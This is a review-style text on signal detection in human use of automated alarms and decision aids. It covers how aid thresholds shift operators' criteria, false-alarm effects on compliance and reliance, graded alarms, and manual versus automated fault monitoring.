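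The script for the informed group also misstated the false-alarm rate as 24% of trials. The aid raised false alarms on 24% of the images without a mine, or 12% of all trials. As published, the script also says that the aid might detect "fewer" mines at the high setting, although it detected more. The alternatives may only have been printed in the wrong order. But if participants heard this version, they would have thought that the liberal aid was worse at both detecting mines and avoiding false alarms. They would then have had reason to discount it altogether, and the small transfer ratio would not show that they had understood its bias.

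### Automation bias or a reasonable response

Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed group's shift reflects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on information from an automated aid. They consider the shift potentially undesirable because the proportion of images with mines had not changed.

However, the best overall criterion depends on more than the base rate. Even an ideal operator's decisions reflect some of the aid's bias, and how much depends on the operator's own ability. The table gives the ideal results for the two sonar settings, assuming that misses and false alarms are equally bad and that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's.

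| Operator's accuracy alone | Overall c, conservative aid | Overall c, liberal aid | Ideal transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (d′ = 1.05) | +0.09 | −0.13 | 0.47 |
| 77% (d′ = 1.5) | +0.04 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| 84% (d′ = 2) | +0.02 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

Weaker operators should depend more on the aid and therefore pass on more of its bias. The participants in the sonar experiment improved from 70% to 84% between the unaided blocks, so their ideal ratio fell from about 0.47 to 0.11 during the session. The uninformed group's ratio of 0.22 is about twice the ideal for their skill in the second unaided block, and less than half the ideal for the skill they started with.

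Less sensible strategies can produce the same figure. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 always uses a criterion of −0.35 after an alarm and +0.35 after silence, whatever the aid's setting. This operator gives the aid less than half the weight they should and never notices that the threshold has moved, but still has a transfer ratio of 0.21. An operator who copies the aid's answer on 22% of trials and decides alone on the rest has a ratio of about 0.22. Real operators may mix the two strategies. In the best-fitting model in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), people sometimes defer to the aid outright and sometimes only shift their criterion.

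Separate criteria after an alarm and after silence would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Knocton and colleagues report only overall bias. Automation bias is therefore only one of several explanations that fit their data. Another is an operator with weak fixed criteria, who relies on the aid too little.

The informed group's ratio of 0.06 is just as hard to interpret, because an operator can have a low ratio either by adjusting correctly to the new threshold or by ignoring the aid. The informed group reported more trust in the aid than the uninformed group, which makes it less likely that they ignored it, but a trust questionnaire does not measure what people did when a rectangle appeared on the image.

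### Other experiments with matched aids

Elvers and Elrif also varied the human's criterion and the alarm's threshold in their experiment on correlated information. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) cite it as one of several experiments in which operators' criteria moved in the right direction after each answer from the aid, but less than was optimal. A criterion that moves too little limits how much of the aid's bias the operator passes on, but only because the aid has little influence overall, so the operator also loses much of the benefit of its information.

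Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, measured the two shifts separately. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits shown for two seconds. In the aided blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") appeared before the grid. After every trial, participants learned whether they had been right and gained or lost ten points. Unaided blocks before and between the aided ones gave a baseline criterion.

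Two of the four aids in the experiment differed only in threshold. Both had a d′ of 1.93, but one had a c of −0.44, giving a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and the other had a c of +0.44, giving rates of 0.70 and 0.08. The d′ of the human-aid team did not differ significantly between the two aids. Across both aids, it was 1.64 in the first aided block and 1.46 in the second, below the aids' own 1.93, so participants would have done better to follow the cue every time.

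With the liberal aid, the green cue had no measurable effect on the criterion, although it was right 90% of the time and the red cue only 75%. An ideal operator would have raised ln β by 2.2 after green and lowered it by 1.1 after red, so participants disregarded the stronger of the two pieces of evidence. This makes the final decisions too liberal, because an aid that makes operators more lenient after an alarm but no stricter after silence can only make the overall criterion more liberal. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on an aid's silence as soon as they have any reason to doubt the aid.

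*Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms* (Meyer and Ballas, 1997) tested a much larger difference in threshold. Participants read a gauge and decided whether a simulated system was intact or malfunctioning. Some worked without warnings, while others received them from a detector exactly as sensitive as they were, with ln β set at either −1 (liberal) or 5 (conservative). If d′ had been 2, for example, the liberal detector would have caught 93% of malfunctions and raised false alarms on 31% of intact cases, whereas the conservative one would have caught about 7% and raised almost no false alarms.

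Participants' responses already differed clearly between the two warning conditions in the first 100 trials. They also differed between the group without warnings and a warning condition with the same optimal β, so the presence of a warning system affected people beyond the information it carried. After this quick adjustment, responses moved only slowly towards the optimum over the remaining 400 trials, and in some conditions not at all. They remained less cautious than optimal throughout. People evidently learn something about an aid's threshold through practice, but several hundred trials may not be enough to correct the remaining error.

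In some tasks people do not adjust to the threshold at all. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) gave each of 60 students one of four alarms, all with a d′ of 2.32. The alarms' hit and false-alarm rates ranged from 0.67 and 0.03 (c = +0.72) to 0.91 and 0.15 (c = −0.15). Participants earned points by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box that represented a mining drill. They could earn 100 more by switching to a hidden window and pressing a key when a cart there had turned red, but they lost 50 if they pressed it while the cart was blue. The alarm indicated that the cart had probably turned red.

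Participants checked the cart after 94% to 99% of alarms whatever the threshold, and the number of checks they made without an alarm did not differ significantly between thresholds. They therefore checked more often when there were more alarms. The cart's colour was plain once they looked, so this experiment concerns the decision to investigate an alarm, not the judgement of ambiguous evidence. It does show one way a designer's choice of threshold can directly affect an operator's behaviour.

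Zuniga and colleagues explain the result with a computer model of simple reward learning. In the model, an action becomes more likely after it leads to a full cart. The alarm was right more often than not in every condition, and false alarms carried no significant penalty, so neither the model nor the participants learned to avoid them. The outcome might have been different if a smaller share of the alarms had been true, or if checking had carried a larger penalty.

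### Baggage screening and the operator's own bias

In the experiments so far, people adjusted too little or not at all. Some evidence from baggage screening suggests the opposite problem, in which a liberal aid's false alarms lead people to use it less than they use an equally accurate conservative aid.

One possible reason is that a false alarm attracts attention, while a missed target may go unnoticed. Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use of an automated aid …*, removed this difference. Young adults searched simulated x-ray images of bags with an aid that gave its judgement in a text message at the start of every trial. A second message after the trial gave feedback, so the aid's misses and false alarms were equally visible. Even so, people performed worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the equally reliable miss-prone one,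 and used its advice less.

A follow-up experiment presented the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, which made the errors less obvious, and the difference between the two aids became smaller. Rice and McCarley concluded that people react more strongly to false alarms than to misses even when both are equally easy to see, and that designers could reduce the problem by rewording an aid's judgements.

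These aids were more extreme than the sonar aid. As Wiczorek and colleagues note, each made only one kind of error. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a target, so its "no target" messages were always right and an ideal operator would have accepted them all. Rejecting some of its alarms was reasonable, but losing confidence in the aid as a whole meant giving up completely reliable information. People who react to false alarms this way may pass on less of the aid's bias, but they make more errors of their own.

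The effect did not appear when Rice's co-author used the same kind of task again. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation …*, tested whether people prefer an aid that errs in the same direction as they do. If they did, an operator who was already liberal would be especially receptive to a liberal alarm. A points system encouraged participants to be conservative, neutral or liberal. They then screened bags alone or with a miss-prone or false-alarm-prone aid, which Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), describes as 95% reliable.

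The results showed no sign of such a preference. Accuracy and response times also gave no evidence that the aid's false alarms were generally more harmful than its misses. The only difference was that participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, whatever their own bias. This could be because a conservative aid's alarms are rarely wrong and need little checking. Bartlett concludes that the harm from false alarms may be less robust than earlier work suggested.

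The missing preference is less surprising than it may seem, because even an ideal operator would agree only slightly more often with an aid that shares their bias. An operator who is lenient because misses are worse than false alarms should also accept alarms more readily and silence less readily. With the sonar aid, an ideal operator with a d′ of 1.5, for whom a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, would agree with the liberal setting on 92% of trials and with the conservative setting on 87%. If the two errors were equally bad, the figure would be 90% for both.

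With a 95%-reliable aid, however, such a difference can only be small. If the aid's errors were split four to one between the two kinds, the same operator would agree with the liberal version on about 99% of trials and the conservative version on 97%. Participants would also see the aid err on only one trial in twenty. Bartlett and McCarley's result is good evidence that operators don't strongly prefer automation whose bias matches their own, but a small preference would be hard to detect with an aid this accurate.

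### When operators copy the bias and when they compensate

When an aid's threshold becomes more liberal, an operator compensates by demanding more evidence both after an alarm and after silence. Compensating requires some knowledge of the new setting. The uninformed participants in the sonar experiment had very little, because they received no feedback and could not always tell a false alarm from a true one. Their clearest clue to the setting was the number of images the aid marked. Participants who missed this clue and kept the same criteria at both settings would have let more of the aid's bias carry over into their own responses, even without deliberately trusting the aid.

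Feedback shows people the aid's errors, but they may still adjust to them in the wrong way. Rice and McCarley's participants received feedback after every trial, yet made too little use of the false-alarm-prone aid. Participants in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues also received it, yet disregarded the liberal aid's green cues. Both groups seem to have responded to false alarms by trusting the aid less overall, when the proper response to a more liberal threshold is to trust an alarm less and the absence of an alarm more.

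Three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings about an aid's errors can make people copy it less. Participants classified fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each sample and was right on all but one type, with a 60/40 split, which it always misclassified. In effect, its cutoff was one step too liberal or one step too conservative. The task was easy enough for participants to see the errors themselves.

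In the first experiment, with 175 students, participants told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was wrong. Those told that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those told that 20% were wrong misclassified 13%. The difference between the uninformed group and the "20% wrong" group was significant only in the second half of the aided trials, by which time the uninformed participants had come to follow the AI more. Performance was no worse on the samples the AI got right, so in this easy task the warning did not lead people to reject good advice.

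Something other than accurate knowledge of the error rate apparently protected the other two groups. The AI was wrong on 17% of trials, and the uninformed group's average estimate of 22% was the closest of the three, yet this group still followed the AI's errors most often. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased, without any figures, also reduced copying.

The direction of the AI's bias mattered less. In the second experiment, unwarned participants misclassified 35% of the relevant samples when the AI's errors were false positives and 24% when they were false negatives. Warned participants misclassified 15% and 19%, respectively. Neither the overall effect of error type nor its interaction with the warning was significant. The third experiment, with 243 people, again found no significant effect of error type, although the result was close (p = 0.06). In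 that experiment, warned participants who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

Operators can keep a bias they copied from an aid after the aid is removed. In the second experiment, once the AI was switched off, unwarned participants still misclassified 31% of the relevant samples if its errors had been false positives and 24% if they had been false negatives. Among warned participants, the figures were 14% and 13%. An operator's unaided performance after working with a biased aid may therefore be an unreliable baseline, which is another reason for caution about the second unaided block in the sonar experiment.

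Instructions that emphasise an aid's errors can also make people more conservative in general. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants searched medical images for cancers, which were rare, sometimes with prompts from an automated aid. Participants whose instructions stressed the aid's costs had a higher c than those whose instructions stressed its benefits. They made fewer false alarms when the aid had marked a cancer that wasn't there, and did not miss significantly more cancers. But the effect of the instructions on c did not differ significantly between images with correct prompts, incorrect prompts and no prompts, so the instructions seem to have made participants more cautious in general rather than changed how they interpreted the prompts.

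Neither kind of warning gives operators the information they would need to compensate exactly. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell operators a liberal aid's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true, since this may guide them better than its error rates do. Switching the sonar aid to the liberal setting lowered this share from 87% to 79% but raised the share of silences that were correct from 80% to 88%. An operator told only about the alarms has reason to trust them less, but no reason to trust the aid's silence more.

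## How frequent false alarms change responses to alarms and to silence

An operator who repeats every answer a liberal aid gives adopts all of its bias. Frequent false alarms make operators less likely to do this, because people who have responded to many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, a name the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used as the title of his 1984 book on false alarms.

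An operator who ignores more alarms has a more conservative criterion (c) after an alarm. Giving the same answers more slowly does not change c, unless the task has a deadline and late answers count as misses. Many experiments on the cry wolf effect report only response times or overall agreement rates, which are not enough to calculate c.

### Slower answers to doubtful alarms

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people respond to warnings with different positive predictive values. Participants also did a background tracking task, and bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. People responded quickly when most warnings were true, but most responses were slow when few warnings were true. At middle-to-low predictive values, response times fell into a short cluster and a long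 one, which suggests that people answered some warnings at once and put others off.

Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to optimal for the payoffs. Answering a warning interrupts the tracking task, so an immediate answer is worthwhile only if the warning is likely enough to be true. For example, if a prompt response to a real danger gains five times as many points as an interruption loses, interrupting the tracking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of warnings are true. Responding slowly to a doubtful alarm can therefore be sensible.

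Operators who wait before responding can also get better evidence. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task and a traffic display with an alert for converging aircraft. Twelve pilots used an alert with a roughly neutral threshold (a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.29), and twelve others used a liberal one (0.91 and 0.47). The liberal alert slowed responses by about a second when tracking was easy, but not overall. The pilots who used it had a sensitivity (d′) of 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the others, although the two alerts were almost equally sensitive.

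Wickens and Colcombe think the delay partly explains this, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer, but they consider much of the improvement unexplained. Tracking was also more accurate with the liberal alert, as expected if pilots checked the traffic display less while the alert was silent. The paper reports the pilots' d′ but not their hit and false-alarm rates, so readers cannot calculate their criteria. The results show that a liberal alert can slow people down without making their decisions worse, at least when about 70% of its alarms are true.

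### Which errors affect compliance and which affect reliance

An ideal operator's compliance depends on the share of alarms that are true, and their reliance depends on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, found roughly this pattern. In two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse performance on the failure task, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

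However, each participant had seen only two or three errors of the more common kind, and there were signs in some of the data that false alarms also reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues therefore designed a more sensitive experiment, described in a 2006 report and a 2007 journal article. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left an allowed range, which happened on 40 of 80 trials.

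One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone aid never raised a false alarm but detected only 8 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

In this experiment, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Participants took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 0.37 seconds for the miss-prone aid. People with no aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds, so using the false-alarm-prone aid slowed their responses.

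The evidence on reliance comes from tracking errors made before any alarm or failure. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, while the other two groups averaged 98 and 131. The false-alarm-prone aid's silence was always correct, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they apparently kept looking at it.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the poor tracking. The many alarms may have interrupted it. False alarms are easy to notice and may have lowered participants' trust in the aid as a whole. Or participants may have looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm faster. The researchers thought participants' slow responses counted against this last explanation. But the aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and people who expect to check an alarm nearly every time have some reason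 to look in advance. If participants did so, their poor tracking would not show that they distrusted the aid's silence.

Dixon and colleagues also report how often participants agreed with each kind of correct and incorrect answer from the aid, so some of the criteria can be calculated.

| Aid and trials | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone, after an alarm | 0.93 | 0.35 | −0.55 |
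| False-alarm-prone, after silence | no signal trials | 0.08 | cannot be calculated |
| False-alarm-prone, all trials | 0.93 | 0.30 | −0.47 |
| Miss-prone, after an alarm | 1.00 | no noise trials | cannot be calculated |
| Miss-prone, after silence | 0.95 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| Miss-prone, all trials | 0.96 | 0.18 | −0.42 |

In this experiment, the cry wolf effect slowed participants' responses to the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms but did not make them refuse to believe the alarms. Their criterion after an alarm was liberal. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is 3.03, as it was without an aid, the ideal criterion is about −0.07, because an alarm that is true 56% of the time is only weak evidence of a failure. Participants accepted about a third of the false alarms, far more than they should have.

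Operators' overall criteria were almost identical with the two aids, although one aid was extremely liberal and the other extremely conservative. With the usual correction for extreme rates, the aids' c values differ by about 3.1 and the operators' by 0.05, a transfer ratio of about 0.02. An ideal operator with a d′ of 3.03 would have a ratio of about 0.01, because someone this good at the task would gain little from such poor aids. Beta did not differ significantly among the four groups either. The false-alarm-prone aid mainly reduced operators' sensitivity, to a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 with the miss-prone aid.

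Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms affect reliance. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system. Everyone used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability, with errors that were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for the others. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Chancey had reported the same pattern in his dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), where higher reliability increased compliance only if the errors were false alarms and increased reliance only if they were misses.

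Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested 68 people on a simulated drone task with a collision-avoidance aid. The conditions included a perfect aid and 70%-reliable aids prone to either false alarms or misses, according to Yamani's slides, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. The researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Both kinds reduced trust by about the same amount, but compliance was lower with the false-alarm-prone aid and reliance was lower with the miss-prone one.

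Trust may explain only part of how people respond to alarms and silence. In both studies, statistical analyses suggested that false alarms reduced compliance by lowering trust, but misses reduced reliance in some other way. People may check a silent aid more often because they know it misses events, however they feel about it. Chancey and colleagues also found evidence that false alarms affected reliance indirectly, through trust, but only among participants in a high-risk condition.

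Neither study's published summary gives the hit and false-alarm rates needed to calculate the criterion c. Lower agreement with alarms does not in itself show distrust. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, someone who never made a mistake would have agreed with all of the miss-prone aid's alarms but only 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's. Participants using the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 67% of its alarms, so they accepted more than they should have, even though they complied less than the other group.

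### Justified discounting and excess distrust

To find out whether people distrust an aid too much, researchers have to compare their behaviour with what the aid's record justifies. In the blurred-digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, people with the liberal aid disregarded its green cues. Another group, whose green cues were right just as often but whose red cues were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, did become more conservative after a green cue.

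The ideal response to green was the same in both groups, so the first group's distrust of green was excessive. However, changing the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on how people responded to red ones. Because people judge an aid's silence partly by its alarms, a liberal aid may lose the main advantage of its threshold, which is that its silence can be trusted.

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had participants monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. This distrust was clearly excessive if participants had enough experience to tell the drones apart.

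*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) shows how the same behaviour can be reasonable with one aid but not with another. Licensed drivers watched short dashcam clips, some with beeps to warn of a hazard. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, so the beeps could be missing or badly timed but never false. The 46 participants located hazards faster with a beep than without one, even when the beep came slightly late.

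In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard. For one group of drivers, the beep sounded on 80% of clips with a hazard and 20% of clips without one. For the other group, it sounded on half of the clips of each kind, so it provided no information. Neither group detected hazards significantly faster or more accurately with a beep. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over an effect by about 19 to 1 for accuracy and 12 to 1 for response time. Accuracy on clips without a hazard also differed little between trials with and without a beep. The drivers' criteria after an alarm and after silence must therefore have been nearly the same.

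That was ideal for the group whose beeps were random, but the other group ignored useful information. An ideal driver who was right on 93% of clips without help from the beeps, roughly the accuracy in this study, would have used them to detect about 97% of the hazards with a beep and 84% of those without one. But using the beeps this way would have raised overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

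False alarms may not have been the only reason people ignored the beeps. The share of clips with a hazard also fell from 100% to 50%, and drivers now had to decide whether there was a hazard. The aid's threshold was neutral, so the study does not isolate the effect of a liberal setting. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as the rate. Their participants heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, while drivers kept responding to imperfect warnings in several simulator studies that used eight or fewer. They also cite evidence that drivers tolerate unnecessary alarms better when they can see a plausible reason for them.

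With practice, people may come closer to the right level of trust. In the meta-analysis *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) distinguished blind compliance, accepting an alarm without checking it, from cross-checking, looking at other information first. Blind compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true, and blind reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct. People cross-checked more when the aid was less accurate.

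In Schuler's own experiments, participants did a tracking task and a detection task with feedback after every trial. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to the accuracy of each, and moved towards the theoretical optimum. Some accepted less accurate detection to gain more points from tracking. These results fit Getty's findings better than those of Wiczorek and colleagues, whose participants also had feedback but let unreliable alarms affect their response to silence. This may be because Schuler's participants could check the evidence before deciding, whereas participants in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues saw a blurred image that disappeared after two seconds.

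### Alarms that report how likely a signal is

A liberal binary alarm causes problems partly because it sounds the same whether the evidence is strong or barely over the threshold. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has two or more thresholds and gives a different message for each level of evidence. Operators can then respond quickly to strong alarms and more cautiously to weak ones.

Suppose the sonar aid combines its two settings, giving a strong alarm when the evidence passes the conservative threshold and a weak alarm when it passes only the liberal one. With 100 signal trials and 100 noise trials, it gives strong alarms on 78 signal trials and 12 noise trials, so 87% of the strong alarms are true. It gives weak alarms on 12 trials of each kind, so half of them are true, the same as the base rate. It stays silent on the rest.

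With equal costs, an ideal operator with a d′ of 1.5 now needs three criteria: −1.25 after a strong alarm, 0 after a weak one and +1.35 after silence. The operator treats a weak alarm as uninformative and judges the image as if working alone. The final hit rate is 0.88, the same as with the liberal alarm, and the false-alarm rate is 0.12, the same as with the conservative one. The ideal operator is right on 88% of trials, slightly more than the 87% at either binary setting.

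Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. As Wickens and Colcombe recount, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that a likelihood alarm improved performance on the alerted task when a concurrent tracking task was difficult, but did not affect the tracking. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, reviews several other studies. In a study of cockpit displays, Bustamante (2008) found that people made more accurate decisions with a likelihood alarm than with a binary one, especially under a high workload. In a driving simulator, Gupta, Bisantz and Singh (2002) found that people drove better when a skid warning grew louder with the danger than when its volume stayed constant.

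Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) made the comparison most relevant to liberal alarms, testing both false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids. According to Swanson, grading the alarms improved decisions only with the false-alarm-prone aid. This makes sense, since a liberal aid produces many weak alarms that grading can separate from the strong ones. But Stanton, Ragsdale and Bustamante (2009) found that people relied less on a graded false-alarm-prone aid than on a binary one. Without the operators' hit and false-alarm rates, it's hard to tell whether they lost useful trust or responded properly to weak alarms.

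Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a graded alert, which said "conflict" or "traffic", or lit the edge of the display red or amber. With the liberal threshold, it reduced pilots' sensitivity when tracking was difficult, and its visual version slowed their responses. The alert's error rates may help explain this. About 71% of its high-level alerts were true, almost the same as the 72% for the plain liberal alert, and half of its middle-level alerts were true. The pilots had an extra category to interpret but could be no more certain about the most serious alerts.

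The usefulness of a graded alarm therefore depends on where its boundaries are. Swanson tested this with 115 students who searched images of simulated cells for an abnormal one. Each student had no aid, a binary aid or one of three graded aids. Every aid had a d′ of 2. The binary aid was neutral, not liberal, and was right 84% of the time. The graded aids indicated "abnormal" or "normal" only if the evidence was clear enough, and otherwise gave a neutral message. Their boundaries were 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 standard deviations apart. From the narrowest setting to the widest, the accuracy of the definite answers rose from 90% to 96%, but their frequency fell from 82% to 47% of trials.

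Students with an aid performed better than those without one. They did slightly better with the graded aids than with the binary aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15), and the distance between the boundaries had no significant effect. Students did not agree significantly more often with the graded aids' correct answers than with the binary aid's.

Even ideal operators would have been about as accurate with the binary aid as with the graded aids. An ideal operator with a d′ of 1.5 would be right on 87.2% of trials with the binary aid and on 88.5%, 88.1% and 86.3% with the graded aids, from the narrowest boundaries to the widest. With 23 students in each group, Swanson's experiment could easily have missed differences this small. The calculation also shows that grading can reduce accuracy if the boundaries are too far apart, because the operator then has to make too many decisions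 without help. In a baggage-screening experiment that Swanson cites, McCarley (2009) found that people were more willing to use a graded aid than a binary one, and preferred a graded aid that gave definite answers more often.

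## Manual and automated operation compared

Researchers use "manual" in two senses. In some experiments, manual operators run a process themselves while watching for faults, and a comparison group watches a machine run it. In others, all operators look for the same events, but the manual operators have no alarm. Only the second comparison measures the effect of an alarm. The first matters because people may report faults more or less readily once a machine takes over control, even if no alarm ever sounds. A study that introduces automatic control and an alarm together cannot separate the two effects.

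### Watching one's own work and watching a machine's

In *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) gave nine people a computer task that required a series of decisions. Each person did the task in both manual and automatic modes, with identical errors to detect. Sensitivity was higher in automatic mode. In manual mode, people had a conservative bias and rated their workload higher. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) extended this work to scheduling in *Monitoring Behavior in Manual and Automated Scheduling Systems*.

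An earlier steering experiment gave a similar result, although the operators did not cause its faults. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection …*, had five student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watch an autopilot do it. Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and the pilots pulled a trigger when they noticed. A response within six seconds counted as a hit. On some trials the pilots also used their other hand to keep a second, unstable cursor centred, at one of two difficulty levels.

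Wickens and Kessel list hit and false-alarm rates for each of the five people. The table gives the average rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Side task | Mode | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Manual | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.15 | +0.62 |
| None | Autopilot | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.58 | +0.28 |
| Easy | Manual | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.91 | +0.70 |
| Easy | Autopilot | 0.64 | 0.13 | 1.47 | +0.38 |
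| Difficult | Manual | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.84 | +0.79 |
| Difficult | Autopilot | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | +0.44 |

Without a side task, all five people had a higher c when they controlled the cursor than when the autopilot did, and four of the five had a lower d′. The individual figures are rough because each person's hit rate in each condition rests on only about 30 faults, but the difference in c is consistent. Wickens and Kessel measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve instead, and described manual detection as only slightly less accurate than detection with the autopilot. Manual detection was also considerably faster.

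The result for sensitivity changed when different people worked in each mode. A year later, in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens divided 18 students into three groups and trained each group in a single mode for three days before any change of mode. Controllers detected faults faster and more accurately than monitors. Their advantage on a score combining speed and accuracy was about five times as large as in the first experiment.

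The monitors had performed almost exactly as before, so the change came from the controllers performing better. Kessel and Wickens suggest that people who alternated between modes paid too little attention to the feel of the joystick when they had control, because they had come to depend on the screen, their only source of information when the autopilot had control. Fuld and Liu's participants also served in both modes. If their habits carried over similarly, the design may have made manual detection look worse than it would among people who only worked manually.

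Kessel and Wickens measured the area under the ROC curve, which does not measure response bias, so their experiment cannot confirm or refute the conservative shift.

### Why people in control might report fewer faults

People may be reluctant to report their own mistakes, which could explain the bias that Fuld and colleagues found. But this is a poor explanation of the similar bias in the first steering experiment, because the computer caused those faults. At most, a person using the joystick could mistake a fault for their own clumsy steering, while someone watching an autopilot could not.

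People may also expect to make fewer errors than a machine. Suppose someone thinks 1 in 20 of their own decisions is wrong, compared with 1 in 10 of the machine's. The odds against an error are then 19 to 1 for the person and 9 to 1 for the machine, so the best ln β is 0.75 higher for the person's own work. With a d′ of 2, c should be 0.37 higher. This higher criterion is right given the belief, but the belief may be wrong. In the experiment by Fuld and colleagues, the errors were identical in the two modes, so they would have given people no reason to expect fewer errors in one mode than in the other.

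Reluctance to admit a mistake could produce almost the same number. If that discomfort halves what a person gains by catching the mistake, the best ln β for that person rises by 0.69 and c by 0.35. The formula for the best cutoff multiplies a term for gains and losses by a term for expected frequencies, so hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot show which one changed. To tell them apart, an experimenter could ask people how many errors they expect, or play them recordings of their own earlier work and tell half of the participants that a machine did it. The second method would also equalise workload.

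Workload may also help explain the bias, since it differed between the modes in the experiment by Fuld and colleagues. The steering data can be used to test this, because Wickens and Kessel varied the side task separately from the mode. Making people busier raised c from 0.62 to 0.79 for controllers and from 0.28 to 0.44 for monitors, but the gap between the modes stayed at about a third of a standard deviation. Monitors with the difficult side task were also less conservative, on average, than controllers with no side task, although this held for only three of the five people. So workload probably contributes to the bias but doesn't explain all of it. The test is imperfect, because steering a cursor and balancing a second one may load people in different ways.

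Part of the shift in c may not reflect any change in willingness to report faults. The steering participants' false-alarm rate was nearly the same in both modes, so their cutoff stayed at nearly the same distance from the peak of the noise curve. The faults produced weaker evidence in manual mode, so fewer of them passed that cutoff. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it rises by half of any fall in d′ when the cutoff does not move. Without a side task, d′ was 0.42 lower in manual mode, which accounts for 0.21 of the 0.34 difference in c, and the remaining 0.13 comes from a stricter cutoff.

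Fuld and colleagues found the same combination of lower sensitivity and a more conservative bias in manual mode. Some of that bias could have arisen in the same way, with people keeping their false alarms steady while missing more errors. Whether that counts as a bias depends partly on how the term is defined. An operator aiming for the best cutoff would have moved it when the evidence became weaker, while one aiming for a fixed number of false alarms would have left it in place.

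The last explanation is that people gain information by controlling a system, which mainly predicts a difference in sensitivity. Wickens and Kessel argued that controllers can feel how their own movements change when a system starts to respond differently. In support, they found that joystick movements sped up after a fault and before the participant reported it. Detections in manual mode also accumulated quickly for about the first second and then more slowly, as they would if an early source of evidence had faded. But a controller who compensates well for a fault also removes its visible effects, which could explain why controllers in the first experiment detected faults faster but missed more of them.

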